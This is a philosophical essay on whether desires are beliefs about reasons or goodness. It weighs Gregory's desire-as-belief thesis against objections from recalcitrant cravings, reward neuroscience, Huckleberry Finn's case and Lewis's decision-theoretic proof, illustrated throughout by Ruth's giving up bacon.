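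Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that people often want something because they have seen a reason for it. Suppose that Ruth, full after lunch, buys vegetables for tomorrow's dinner. She wants them, in the sense that she is trying to get them, but on Nagel's view that desire may follow from her realising that she will have a reason to eat tomorrow. A Humean will answer that she has always had a general desire for her own future comfort. But if the only evidence for this desire is that she went shopping, citing it restates that she went without explaining why. To meet Nagel's objection, Humeans need independent evidence of the desire.

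T. M. Scanlon went further in 1998, holding that only judgments about reasons move people to act intentionally. Timothy Schroeder, co-author of the reward theory, explains this view in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (2017), edited by Lauria and Deonna. Scanlon sometimes uses "desire" more narrowly, for a pattern of attention. Someone who desires cake in this sense keeps noticing its sweetness and all its chocolate frosting, but isn't moved to eat it until they judge that the sweetness is a reason to. Scanlon's own example is a craving for a new computer. He looked eagerly through the newspaper advertisements every Tuesday even though he judged that he had no reason to buy one.

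### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory agrees with the Humeans that only desires move people, and with Scanlon that judgments about reasons move them too. Both can be true if some judgments about reasons are desires. According to Gregory's summary of the book *Desire-as-Belief* (2021), to desire something is to believe that one has a normative reason to bring it about. A normative reason is anything that counts in favour of doing something, such as the fun of reading a novel. On this view, the stronger a person thinks the reason is, the stronger the desire.

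According to Michael Milona's review of *Desire as Belief*, Gregory compares desire to disbelief. Disbelieving that it is raining is just believing that it isn't raining, with no further attitude involved. In the same way, Ruth's desire to spare pigs would just be her belief that she has a reason to spare them. Gregory writes of reasons instead of goodness because of cases like Satan, who wants to do things precisely because they are evil. Satan can believe he has reasons to do evil without believing that evil is good.

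The main argument is that beliefs about one's own reasons can move people to act, and only desires can do that, so these beliefs are desires. This resembles inferring that water is H2O from the premises that H2O can quench thirst and that only water can.

Other philosophers have used almost the same premises to conclude that moral judgments are desires, not beliefs. Gregory replies that many judgments about what people ought to do move nobody. Jane may judge that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present without being inclined to do anything about it. If she thinks everyone ought to look after only themselves, she may even judge that Jeff ought to exploit her, and she will hardly be moved to help him do it. So a judgment moves a person only if it is about that person's own reasons. On Gregory's thesis, then, Ruth's belief that raising pigs for bacon is wrong isn't enough to move her.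 She also has to believe that this gives her a reason to act. Someone who thought bacon wrong, but saw no reason to do what is right, could go on eating it without conflict.

Gregory's second argument is about rationality. If Linda believes she has a reason to visit her father, it is to that extent rational for her to visit him. Desires seem to have the same effect. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, it seems more rational for Vernon to buy one, even if both would enjoy it equally. A mere disposition to buy milkshakes would explain why Vernon buys one but not why it makes sense for him to. If wanting a milkshake is believing that there is a reason to have one, desires have this effect because they are beliefs about reasons. The thesis would also explain why desires respond to evidence, to whatever extent they do.

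### Hunger, smoking and the dentist

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017), Gregory answers several objections, though not David Lewis's mathematical one. One objection is that a single state can't have both directions of fit, because it would have to both disappear and persist when the same claim turned out to be false. Gregory replies that the state has two contents. Ruth's belief represents it as true that she has a reason to avoid bacon, and represents her avoiding bacon as something to make true. Her conduct needs to change if she eats some, and her belief needs to change if she finds out that pigs feel nothing.

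Even the desire to eat usually depends on a belief about reasons. Gregory separates this desire from the feeling of hunger, which is mostly in the abdomen. People often want dessert when they aren't hungry, and someone on a religious fast can be hungry without wanting to eat. Hunger simply comes over people, and they usually want to eat because they take it as a reason to. This account fits hunger well but Ruth's craving less well, because she had an appetite for bacon in particular and not just a feeling in her stomach.

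Weakness of will is a problem for the opposite reason, since it seems to involve a belief about reasons without a desire. Sally knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking, but keeps smoking. Gregory answers that she does want to stop, which is why her situation is so frustrating, but she isn't motivated enough. A desire has the power to motivate but doesn't always do so, just as beer doesn't always inebriate. People can also sound as if they lack a desire that they have. Tabatha, whose teeth are in an awful state, insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist, then gets into a taxi and says that she does. She wants to go despite not wanting the pain.

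The comparison with beer creates a new difficulty, because how drunk beer makes people depends partly on the people. Suppose Ruth and her sister are equally sure that they have a reason to give up bacon, but only Ruth gives it up. Something other than that belief must explain the difference. A Humean will say that Ruth cares more about pigs, and that this is what Humeans always meant by "desire". Gregory could instead point to tiredness, depression or habit, and in many cases that would be right. But if the sister were well rested and cheerful, with no habit in the way, the Humean explanation would be hard to reject.

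Gregory's reply to Scanlon's computer example also distinguishes how strongly a person wants something from how often they think about it. Gregory suggests that Scanlon did see some reason to buy the computer, since it would be faster and more fun, and that he wanted it only weakly, even if it kept coming to mind. Gregory wants to avoid torturing people far more than he wants bacon sandwiches, but he thinks about the sandwiches much more often. This is a good reason not to measure Ruth's values by how often she thinks of bacon.

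### The soup kitchen, the latte and the paint

Milona thinks that Gregory's arguments are hard to resist but offers three cases against them. In one, Kunal's friend asks whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. Kunal says he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but he thinks he has most reason to help, so they should go. Gregory could say, as with Tabatha, that Kunal wants to go and also wants to rest. Milona answers that Kunal is explaining his action by his belief, and that he "wants" to go only in the loose sense in which people want whatever they are trying to do. If Kunal describes himself correctly, a belief about reasons has moved him without a desire in any ordinary sense. That would undermine the premise that only desires move people, which Gregory borrows from the Humeans, but it would not undermine the belief account of values.

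In another of Milona's cases, a person strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the same money on food for a homeless person. Gregory measures the strength of a desire by how strong the person thinks the reason is, which implies that buying the latte is rational, other things being equal. Milona thinks this gives desire too large a role in making actions rational. Gregory can reply that the person must think the latte matters more. But plenty of people who buy the latte would deny thinking so, and they don't seem to be lying.

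Milona finds the paint case the most forceful. Someone who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie, their favourite treat, and feels strongly drawn to drink it. They know it would taste awful, and they are sure they have no reason to drink it. If the attraction is a desire, and desires are beliefs about reasons, they believe both that they have a strong reason to drink the paint and that they have none. Milona doubts that people in this situation are so confused. The paint seems to look worth drinking the way a stick in water looks bent, even to someone who knows better. Gregory can call the attraction something close to a desire, or attribute it to thirst, but thirst alone wouldn't make paint more tempting than a glass of water. It is simpler to say that some desires aren't beliefs. This is compatible with the belief account, since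 Watson had already distinguished what people want from what they value.

### What happens before an arm moves

Schroeder thinks that neuroscience can provide the independent evidence needed to answer Nagel's objection. He explains in his chapter that the parts of the cortex that handle perception and thought constantly prepare the body for movements, many of them incompatible. Seeing a friend, for example, may prepare the body for both a hug and a handshake. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold these movements back by default and release only some of them. Which ones they release depends partly on perception and thought and partly on dopamine from the reward system. Anyone who holds, as Scanlon does, that beliefs about reasons alone move a person to act has to explain the role of dopamine.

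Thoughts seem to depend on the reward system to produce ordinary action, even though they have a direct route to the brain areas that control movement. A movement that took only this route would have to overcome the restraint of the basal ganglia. This seems to happen in Tourette syndrome, where people make sudden movements and sounds that feel alien to them. Thoughts can also work through the basal ganglia with little help from the current reward signal, but that requires connections that earlier rewards have strengthened, which is how habits work.

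Schroeder illustrates habit with an experiment in which people guessed whether arbitrary pictures predicted rain or sunshine and then learned whether they were right. People with amnesia improved almost as quickly as healthy people, though they couldn't remember the training. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine cells, remembered the training normally but kept guessing almost at random. Most deliberate actions seem to be neither tics nor habits.

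Another view, that the reward signals are themselves the judgments about reasons, faces three objections. If it were true, people with Parkinson's so severe that they can't move would have lost the ability to judge what they have most reason to do, and patients don't describe the disease that way. Reward signals also lack the connections that would let people be conscious of particular judgments or remember them. And increased activity in the reward system normally causes pleasure, whereas judging that one has a reason to act normally doesn't.

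Schroeder thinks the most promising view is a combination, in which a sincere judgment about reasons may consist of a thought in the cortex together with its connection to the reward system. But tastes and colours have the same kind of connection. The taste of a mango can lead someone to reach for another slice without any judgment about reasons, and Scanlon would have to say that reaching for it wasn't an action.

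In *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology* (2015), Schroeder lets philosophers count activity in several brain areas as one belief, as long as the whole collection does what they think beliefs do. His example is Farhad, who raises his hand to vote for a strike because he thinks it best. If Farhad later remembers this thought, whatever made up the thought must have affected the hippocampus, which people need to form memories of events. If the supposed belief also includes activity that gives him pleasure when he gets his way and moves him much as hunger moves him to eat, then that activity does what a desire does. Farhad still has a desire, even if philosophers call the whole collection a belief.

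That is a fair rule, but Gregory may welcome the result, since Gregory's thesis is that one state is both a belief and a desire. Gregory also has a better answer than Scanlon to the objection about Parkinson's. Someone who can't move could be an extreme version of Sally, with the belief and the desire intact but no motivation. The objection may also count against Schroeder. A patient who can't reach for a glass of water presumably still wants the water, so the desire must survive the damage to the reward system's output. If Schroeder replies that desires depend on earlier parts of the pathway, a defender of the belief account can say the same about beliefs.

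Ruth's appetite for mangoes remains a problem for Gregory, who has to find a belief about reasons behind every taste. But Schroeder argues against the claim that beliefs or similar states are the *only* source of action, so someone can still hold that Ruth's concern for pigs is a belief and that her appetite for mangoes isn't.

Schroeder's account of the brain also leaves open how Ruth's thought about pigs came to affect her reward system. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responds to some thoughts as rewards but not to others. These dispositions are fairly stable but can change. If only past rewards can change them, reinforcement built her new value. If understanding an argument can change them too, her belief could have motivated her on its own. A map of the brain's connections would look much the same in either case.

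### Wants as predictions

Some neuroscientists and philosophers have tried in another way to explain desires as something like beliefs. According to the theory of active inference, the brain predicts what the senses will register and works to reduce any mismatch by changing either the prediction or the world. When someone reaches for a mug, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire* (2020) that desires are webs of such predictions, so that a single construct serves as both belief and desire.

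Active inference gives little support to the belief account. On this theory, a hungry person's brain predicts that they will eat, but that prediction is not a belief that eating is good or that there is reason to eat. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains that "belief" has its statistical meaning in the theory, not its everyday one.

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object that treating desires as predictions erases the difference between expecting something and wanting it. One state can't represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they would like it to be on a mug. Supporters of the theory answer that the brain gives less weight to the senses until the movement is complete. But people can follow their own movements and correct a reach when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues add that giving more weight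 to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could change it, so a prediction strong enough to work as a desire is too resistant to evidence to work as a belief.

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), describes a similar problem raised by the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose a person drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to survive long periods of thirst without water, or it would fade just when the person most needed to drink. But it has to change at once if they learn that the water is contaminated. Nobody could have every such exception built in beforehand. A simpler explanation is that the person has a separate desire for tap water and loses it when they learn of the contamination.

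Junker and colleagues argue that newer versions of the theory have brought desires back. In these models, the brain compares plans partly by how well they lead to preferred outcomes, so a person can believe they are in one situation while preferring another. *Active Inference* (2026) likewise describes the theory as keeping belief and desire distinct, even though it expresses preferences as probabilities.

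Gregory's thesis avoids the problem with the mug, because a person can believe there is a reason to hold a mug without believing that they are already holding it. Similarly, Ruth can believe she has a reason to refuse bacon while knowing that she has just eaten some.

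## Why do cravings persist after a person judges them mistaken?

Ruth gave up bacon within a week of her friend's argument, but she kept craving it long afterwards. If a desire is a belief about one's reasons, as Gregory holds, her craving was a belief that she had a reason to eat bacon. She should have lost the craving once she sincerely concluded that she had no such reason.

Some cravings only appear to conflict with a person's judgment. Ruth might want bacon for its taste and want to avoid it for the sake of the pigs, just as Tabatha wanted to see the dentist but not to feel the pain. In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* (2018), Gregory compares such conflicts to wanting both beer and good health. Both are worth having, so the beliefs that there is reason to pursue each can both be true. The belief account has difficulty with recalcitrant desires, which persist even though the person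 no longer sees anything worth wanting in their object.

Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, describes a case designed to leave a person with a desire but no reason to act on it. Tom wants a slice of cake only for its thick chocolate coating, since the sponge looks dry. A scientist then alters him so that any contact with the chocolate will cause enough pain to cancel out the pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and decides that the coating is now a reason not to eat the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat it when he looks at it. Shaw argues that Tom no longer believes he has a reason to eat the cake, so his remaining desire can't be that belief.

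### Can people believe both things?

Gregory's defence, in a chapter called *Irrationality*, is partly that beliefs can be irrational too. Milona's review of *Desire as Belief* gives the example of ascetics who believe that pleasure provides no significant reasons but still give in to particular pleasures. Gregory suggests that their general belief conflicts with their beliefs about those particular pleasures. This is plausible, since people often fail to apply a general opinion to the case in front of them. It is less plausible for Tom, or for the thirsty worker tempted by red paint, because each has just judged the very thing that tempts him.

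Addiction is a harder case for Gregory. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* discusses Amy, who craves heroin but believes she has very little reason to take it. She may have a weak desire that motivates her far more than it should, or a primitive drive, which is not a desire, may be compelling her. Gregory is most inclined to combine these explanations and add a real desire to avoid withdrawal. Shaw objects to the idea of a drive, arguing that Tom isn't an addict and that it would be special pleading to deny that he has a desire just because it persists despite his judgment.

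McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, grants that some beliefs survive strong evidence against them but argues that Gregory, who holds that desires are beliefs about reasons, overestimates how closely desires follow evidence. We expect people to drop a belief almost as soon as they learn it is false, but we don't expect someone to stop wanting a third coffee as soon as they accept that it will make them feel sick. If desires were beliefs, this difference in what we expect would be a systematic mistake. Gregory could reply that beliefs about reasons are more prone to irrationality than other beliefs. But desires should then be about as responsive to evidence as other beliefs about reasons, and McCormack thinks they are less responsive.

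McCormack appeals to ordinary expectations and doesn't measure how fast beliefs and desires change. Still, Ruth's case supports the argument, because her opinion of bacon changed in a week but her desire for it did not. People with a stubborn belief usually defend it by finding fault with the evidence or looking for exceptions, whereas Ruth can crave bacon without doubting anything her friend said.

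### A craving as an appearance

Several philosophers think that to desire something is for it to seem good, whatever the person believes about it. They compare this to the way a straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. On this view, Ruth's craving persists because bacon still seems good to her, and she isn't contradicting herself, just as the person looking at the stick isn't.

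Dennis Stampe defended an early version of this view, and Graham Oddie developed it further in his 2005 book, *Value, Reality and Desire*. According to Chappell's (2007) review of the book, Oddie treats desires as experiences of value, and people normally base their beliefs about what is good on these experiences. They can also form such beliefs in other ways, such as by taking someone's word for it, and then they may feel no desire. Sergio Tenenbaum uses "appearance" more broadly, to include the way a defendant can appear innocent when only part of the evidence is considered.

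On this view, a change of values can happen in two stages. Ruth first changed her mind about bacon, and over the next ten years it lost its appeal. "I was wrong" describes the first stage and "I used to want that" describes the second. The second stage may never happen, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Even then, her change of mind would be no less sincere. The view is compatible with much of the reinforcement account, since past rewards could have made bacon seem good.

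One of Gregory's three objections is that desires respond to reasoning and advice, but appearances do not. Gregory saw a thrilling trailer for a remake of *Conan the Barbarian* and a dull one for *The King's Speech*. After reviewers and friends said that the first film was terrible and the second excellent, Gregory wanted to see only the second, in line with belief and against appearances. Expectations may sometimes affect how things look, but not rationally. Telling someone that there are snakes nearby may make vines look like snakes, and so may telling them that there are none.

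McCormack answers that knowledge can change appearances in an orderly way. In one example, young eucalyptus trees with round leaves and old ones with long leaves look like two species to Giulia. Once a friend explains how the leaves change with age, she sees a single species. A vegan who wants marshmallows may find them repulsive after learning that they contain gelatine. McCormack proposes that beliefs, memories and imagination supply a picture of an option, and that a capacity for feeling then picks out what is good in it. New information changes the picture, and usually the desire too. For example, remembering that you have just brushed your teeth can put you off coffee.

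The capacity can also go wrong. McCormack suggests that it picks out pleasure more readily than complicated moral values, just as a baby's cry stands out among equally loud sounds. It may also respond to things that merely resemble something good, as the paint resembles a smoothie. This explains why bodily appetites tend to be more stubborn than other desires. But the proposal can fit almost any single case, because it allows a desire either to change with the picture or to stay the same.

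Gregory also objects that desires can be irrational, while appearances can't. Suppose someone would rather take the train to a conference than fly, because the train is greener, and would rather fly than stay at home, but would rather stay at home than spend so long on the train. These circular preferences seem irrational, but nobody is irrational for seeing an illusion in which three lines each look longer than the next. McCormack replies that desires can be irrational in combination with a person's other attitudes, even if no desire is irrational by itself. That may not satisfy Gregory, since a combination of illusions isn't irrational either.

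The remaining objection, which Gregory considers the most important, is that wanting something normally makes it rational to pursue it, whereas appearances make it rational only to believe things. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines would be foolish to bet that one is longer, however they look. This is a good objection to treating every desire as an appearance, but it makes the comparison more convincing for recalcitrant desires. If Tom eats the cake while sure it will only hurt him, he seems to be making much the same mistake as someone who makes that bet.

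The simplest way to accommodate both sides is to treat cravings as appearances and considered plans as closer to beliefs. Gregory objects that a unified theory of desire would be better. Shaw is willing to accept that desires come in several kinds, which seems reasonable because Ruth's craving and her plans for dinner respond so differently to evidence.

### Wanting without liking

Some addicts report seeing nothing good in what they crave, which conflicts with the appearance view's assumption that people see something good in whatever they crave. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain such cravings by distinguishing "wanting", the motivation to get something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. They propose that repeated drug use can make the brain's wanting system more sensitive to the drug and its cues, even as the drug becomes less enjoyable.

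In an experiment reported in 1998, researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate by themselves, but when sugar solution touched their tongues they licked their lips, a sign of pleasure, as much as normal rats. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, summarises later work by Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach showing that liking and wanting can each change without the other. Stimulating one small region of the ventral striatum made animals show more pleasure at their food without eating more. Suppressing that region reduced their pleasure but not the amount they ate. Stimulating a different region made them eat more vigorously and work harder for food, but they showed no more signs of pleasure.

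The human evidence is more limited. In some older studies, people could press a button to stimulate areas near their striatum. Some pressed it almost continually, but they showed little enjoyment and mainly reported an urge to press it again. Researchers at first thought they had found the brain's pleasure centre, but Berridge and Kringelbach later reinterpreted the results as wanting without liking.

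*Liking versus Wanting* argues that such cravings are not just habits. An addict who can't inject a drug may work out how to snort it, and will become upset if that fails too. Habits, by contrast, are familiar movements that people can usually interrupt without distress. The paper concludes that the reward system can give a person a goal directly, without making it seem good. It compares this to playing one more game of solitaire after the game has become boring.

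If this is right, some cravings are neither beliefs nor appearances of value. A defender of either view can answer that even these addicts see some good in the drug, because it will relieve the urge, but that doesn't explain why the urge arose. The rat experiments don't settle this, because they measured eating, effort and facial reactions, not what the animals saw as good. Ruth's craving was probably different, because bacon still smelled delicious to her.

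The 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, part of which Carruthers summarises in *Pleasure and Desire*, draws on the science of emotion to divide desire into two parts. One part is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When someone considers an option, their brain responds to the thought of it with some pleasure or displeasure, which influences the decision. The other part is an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless the person suppresses it. The urge affects decisions only indirectly, through the displeasure that suppressing it can cause.

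Carruthers thinks the pleasure can be correct or incorrect because it represents adaptive value, roughly how useful something is for survival and reproduction. On this view, Ruth's craving might be accurate. Bacon is rich in fat, and the gut responds to fat by sending reward signals to the brain. Her judgment about the pigs gives her no reason to doubt that bacon is nourishing, so it is unsurprising that the craving persists.

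### Huckleberry Finn and Jim

A feeling that resists a judgment can be wiser than the judgment, though the reverse has seemed true so far. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses such a case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As Jim seems close to freedom, Huck's conscience troubles him, because he has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner has never harmed Huck. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two armed men then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell the truth but can't, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

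Bennett emphasises that Huck has no arguments on Jim's side. All his principles favour turning Jim in, and only his sympathy holds him back. On the simplest belief account, Huck values respect for a slaveholder's property, and his loyalty to Jim is an urge like Ruth's craving. Watson's definition of valuing something as thinking it good seems to imply the same. Gregory could answer that Huck also believes, without putting it into words, that he has a reason to protect Jim. This is more plausible than it was for the paint, because weeks together on a raft have given Huck plenty of evidence for such a belief. But if the only sign of the belief is that he protects Jim, it does little to explain why he protects him.

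A reinforcement theorist would say that Huck had two values, a conscience built by praise, scolding and threats of hell, and a loyalty built by Jim's company and kindness. This fits Huck's own remark that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. But the theory doesn't explain why his loyalty seems to be not only stronger than his conscience but also right about something his conscience had wrong.

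The appearance view can explain that. McCormack allows that a person may correctly sense what is good despite believing otherwise. Similarly, someone might mistake a drawing for the Müller-Lyer illusion and tell themselves that the lines are equal, even though the lines differ and they can see the difference. Huck could see that Jim mattered, though he held no principle to that effect. Arpaly and Schroeder called such cases "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what is best, and in the inverse kind the person does better by doing so.

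A persistent feeling can therefore be a reason to reconsider a judgment. But Ruth's craving persisted too, so persistence alone can't show which feelings to trust. Asking what caused the feeling may help. Bennett recommends using sympathy to check one's principles, and contrasts Huck with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who thought it his duty to overcome sympathy for his victims. But this advice already favours sympathy over other feelings, and someone with Huck's upbringing would need a reason to accept it.

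Readers who feel sure that loyalty was Huck's real value may get some of that confidence from their own opinion of slavery. In experiments, people tend to see a desire that someone rejects as part of that person's true self if they themselves think the desire is good, but not if they think it is bad.

Huck never revises his principles. After lying to the two men, he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest. Later he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then firmly decides to help Jim and tears it up, though he still believes that helping him is wrong and expects to go to hell for it.

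### Wanting to be rid of a want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt proposed another way to separate urges from commitments. People have desires about their own desires, including which ones they want to act on. Frankfurt describes two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other is happy to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The first addict's craving is an urge that overrides a commitment to abstain, while the second addict is committed to taking the drug.

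Ruth's craving counts as an urge on this test because she wants not to be moved by it. Huck's case is less clear. When he calls himself weak, he seems to want his conscience to win, which would make his loyalty to Jim the urge. By the time he tears up the letter, he has committed himself to that loyalty, though his moral beliefs haven't changed and he still thinks it wrong.

Wanting to lose a desire also differs from judging its object bad. A man on a diet may think cake is one of the best things in life and still wish he didn't want it. Gregory's *Irrationality* concludes that desires about one's own desires matter little to whether akrasia occurs. Such desires also don't reliably show that a person has revised a judgment, since Ruth could wish her craving away just because it was a nuisance.

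Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire. If Ruth's desire for bacon doesn't count as what she really wants, it is unclear why her desire to be rid of it should. She might also have a third desire, to stop being so strict with herself. Frankfurt held that a person can end this series by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson found that arbitrary. He argued that people usually start by asking what is worth doing, rather than by evaluating their desires, and endorse a desire because of the answer. On this view, endorsement depends on a belief about what is good.

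Watson partly retreated in 1987, accepting that people can wholeheartedly support something they don't judge best. Huck seems to be an example when he tears up the letter. Under Byrnes's explanation of disowned urges, endorsement would also be a kind of wanting, since endorsing or disowning an urge consists in liking or disliking a thought about oneself. Either theory can explain why Ruth might stop minding her craving if she learned that pigs feel nothing. She may no longer believe that bacon is worth avoiding, or she may still want to prevent suffering but no longer have that reason to resist.

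The two views differ over what was wrong with Huck's first decision, to turn Jim in, which he fully endorsed when he set off in the canoe. If that endorsement was a belief about what was right, it was false, and the sympathy that stopped him was evidence against it. If it was only a want, it could have rested on false beliefs about Jim, but the want itself could not be mistaken.

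## Does the mathematics of rational choice rule out values as beliefs?

If Huck's wish to turn Jim in was a belief about what was right, it should have responded to evidence as other beliefs do. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis argued that even a perfectly rational person could not keep their desires matched to their beliefs about what is right. His proof concerns a person who has no cravings or weakness of will and simply learns something new.

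Lewis's paper *Desire as Belief* (Gregory's later book has the same title) opens with a vote in a philosophy department. A voter must choose between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. The voter backs Meane, believing this would be good. Opponents of Hume see a belief overriding a desire, but Lewis saw two desires, a warm one for a pleasant colleague and a cold one for the best candidate. The opponents can answer that the cold desire is the belief that appointing Meane would be good. Lewis used decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to test that answer.

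### Credence, desirability and news

Decision theorists describe a rational person's state of mind with two kinds of number. Credence, written P(A), is how sure the person is that A is true, from 0 to 1. Desirability, written V(A), is how good they expect things to be if A is true. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, which Lewis used, V(A) is an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. For example, Ruth thinks that if her office canteen stops selling bacon, there is a 3/4 chance it will sell mushrooms instead, which she values at 8, and a 1/4 chance it will sell ham, which she values at 0. The desirability of the canteen stopping is then 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 0 = 6.

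When rational people learn something, they rule out every possibility in which it is false and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Decision theorists call this conditionalisation. If Ruth learns that the canteen can't get ham, the chance of mushrooms rises to 1 and the desirability of its stopping rises to 8.

Lewis's thesis links the two kinds of number. For any claim A, let Å (pronounced "A halo") be the claim that A is good. The thesis is that a rational person always desires A exactly as much as they believe it to be good:

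V(A) = P(Å)

Degrees of belief and desire both range from 0 to 1. If Ruth is 70% sure that it would be good for the canteen to stop selling bacon, her desire for it to stop has a strength of 0.7.

Lewis also assumed that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged, an assumption later writers call Invariance. He reasoned that a complete description of a possible situation includes what is good in it, so nobody needs to consult their own opinions to value it. He imagined a situation in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly. He gave this situation almost no credence but had to admit that, as described, it would be good.

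The thesis and Invariance together imply that

P(Å) = V(A) = V(A) after learning A = P(Å) after learning A = P(Å given A)

The first and third steps follow from the thesis, the second from Invariance, and the last from conditionalisation. So A and Å must be independent, which means that learning whether the canteen stops selling bacon cannot change how likely Ruth thinks it is that stopping would be good.

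### How an ordinary update breaks the match

Ruth could satisfy this condition today and fail it tomorrow. Suppose she thinks four cases equally likely, then learns that at least one of A and Å is true.

| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| The canteen stops, and stopping is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The canteen stops, and stopping is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The canteen carries on, and stopping would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
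| The canteen carries on, and stopping would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(Å) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(Å given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Williams's *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010) sets out Lewis's proof in a form that shows what happens to Ruth's desire. Williams holds the values of complete situations fixed. Suppose the canteen's stopping is worth 1 to Ruth if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Before the news, V(A) is 1/2, which matches her credence that stopping is good. The news rules out only a case in which the canteen carries on, so V(A) is still 1/2. But her credence that stopping is good has risen to 2/3, so the thesis is now false of her.

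A person's desires can match their beliefs about the good at one moment, but Lewis argues that the match won't last when the person changes their mind. His objection therefore bears directly on how people could revise their values.

It is hard to imagine how Ruth could learn "A or Å" and nothing else. Williams doubts that every claim is something a person could learn by itself, and thinks this is the natural place to challenge the proof. But the same problem arises with more ordinary news. Suppose a colleague Ruth trusts tells her that the manager would stop selling bacon only if stopping were good. That rules out the second case in the table and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. Her credence that stopping would be good is again 2/3, but V(A) is now 1, because the canteen will stop only if stopping is good. Her desire seems sensible, since an announcement that the canteen had stopped would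 be excellent news, because it would remove her doubts about whether stopping was good.

This suggests that Lewis's equation uses the wrong belief. Ruth's desire depends on how good she thinks things would be *given that* the canteen stops. Huw Price proposed a thesis of this kind in 1989, with P(Å given A) in place of P(Å), and Lewis's proof does not refute it.

### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, made a similar proposal that allows for degrees of goodness. A rational person desires A as much as the goodness they expect if A is true:

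V(A) = the sum, over every degree i, of i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A)

If Ruth thinks that the canteen stopping would give a 60% chance of a world good to degree 10 and a 40% chance of one good to degree 5, her desire for it to stop should have degree 8. Learning that it has stopped doesn't change these probabilities, because they already assume that it has.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) give a separate reason to want degrees of goodness in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. They imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain, say 0.9, that saving Ann would be good, and saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. On Lewis's thesis, your credence that saving both would be good would then have to be about 1.8, which is impossible. To avoid this, you could be at most 50% sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends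 in the water, you could be at most one-sixth sure. The example refutes Lewis's thesis without assuming Invariance, but it doesn't count against Broome's.

Lewis did not try to refute every thesis of this kind. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that Lewis considered the view that desire for A equals the probability of something objectively good given A, and called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". Lewis thought Price's proposal amounted to the same view. He objected that it was the wrong kind of opposition to Hume, because it would make rational people with the same starting credences and evidence want the same things. But many defenders of the belief account would gladly accept that consequence.

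A drawback of Broome's thesis is that there may be no single belief of the form "it would be good if the canteen stopped" that always matches Ruth's desire, which depends on her beliefs about whole outcomes. The difficulty comes from another of Lewis's results. In 1976 he argued that, except in trivial cases, no claim has a probability that always equals the probability of B given A, however a person's credences change. Broome therefore refuses to equate the probability that A is good to some degree with the probability that the world is good to that degree given A. Williams finds it natural to want more, since people seem to be moved by beliefs like "giving this money to charity is good". I think this is a modest loss, because Ruth's desire could still follow entirely from her beliefs about the good.

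Campbell tries to recover the single belief, starting from the claim H, that something good obtains. A rational person is certain that it would be good for something good to obtain, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and its denial a desirability of 0. Using Jeffrey's averaging rule and Invariance, Campbell derives P(Å) = P(H given A). On this view, the credence that A is good is already conditional on A, so learning A can't change it, and Lewis went wrong by treating A and Å as separate claims that could be true or false in any combination, as the four cases above do.

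Lewis could take this derivation as a second proof of his own conclusion. If P(Å) must always equal a conditional probability, the 1976 result implies that there is no such claim as Å. Campbell accepts that Lewis could argue this way, but replies that it would be a new argument resting on a disputed result. That reply is fair as a criticism of Lewis's original proof, but it does little to help a defender of the belief account, who needs "A is good" to be something a person can believe and be wrong about.

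### Letting "good" change its meaning

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) suggests that what "good" means may depend on the speaker's state of mind, much as what "It is raining here" claims depends on the speaker's location. Lewis's thesis pairs each A with a single Å, fixed for every person at every time. Hájek and Pettit allow a new Å whenever a person's credences or desires change. After Ruth learns "A or Å", her sentence "stopping is good" may express a different claim, with a probability of 1/2 that her desire still matches.

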